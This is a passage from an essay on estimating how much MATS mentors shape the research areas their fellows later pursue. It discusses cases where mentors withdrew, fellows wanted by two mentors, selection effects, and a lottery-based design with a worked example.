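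Something close to this happened in winter 2022–23, when, according to Kidd's comment, MATS mentors Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo both declined to accept anyone past the training program. Their trainees might show what people drawn to governance and strategy do without a full stream. But Kidd doesn't say why the two declined. If they thought the trainees weren't ready, the group is weaker than other mentors' fellows. If they were too busy, the comparison may be fair, although the trainees still had some contact with them.

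There will never be many such cases. A mentor who withdraws because of illness or a new job affects perhaps four people, and the program will usually try to place them with a similar mentor. Collecting enough cases would take years, though recording each one would take almost no effort.

### When two mentors want the same fellow

The most informative comparison may be among people whom two mentors in different areas both wanted. One mentor in winter 2023–24 believed that at least one of their fellows had an offer from another mentor. MATS can now identify these people from the rankings it uses for matching. For example, an interpretability mentor and a control mentor might both rank the same fellows highly. If those fellows go on to work in whichever area they trained in, their mentors probably influenced that choice.

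Fellows' own preferences are the main obstacle to inferring a mentor's influence from a persistence rate. Someone who preferred interpretability is more likely to join the interpretability stream and to stay in the area, whatever the mentor does. To account for this, researchers would have to compare fellows who ranked the same two mentors in the same order but ended up in different streams because one was full. Even then, the interpretability mentor would have taken the applicants who suited the stream best, so only those close to the cutoff would be useful for the comparison, and each cohort might have just a handful.

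A program could rule out selection by drawing lots when the fellow and both mentors have no strong preference, because chance would then decide who trains where. Suppose that over several cohorts, 80 people agree to this, and 40 are assigned to interpretability and 40 to control. If 26 of those who trained in interpretability later work in it, compared with 16 of those who trained in control, the interpretability mentors' influence relative to the control mentors is 65% − 40% = 25 percentage points.

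The result would apply only to people willing to leave the choice to chance. They are probably easier to influence than someone who has wanted to work on interpretability since college, so the effect on fellows in general would be smaller than 25 points. They are also the people for whom a program's choice of mentor matters most.
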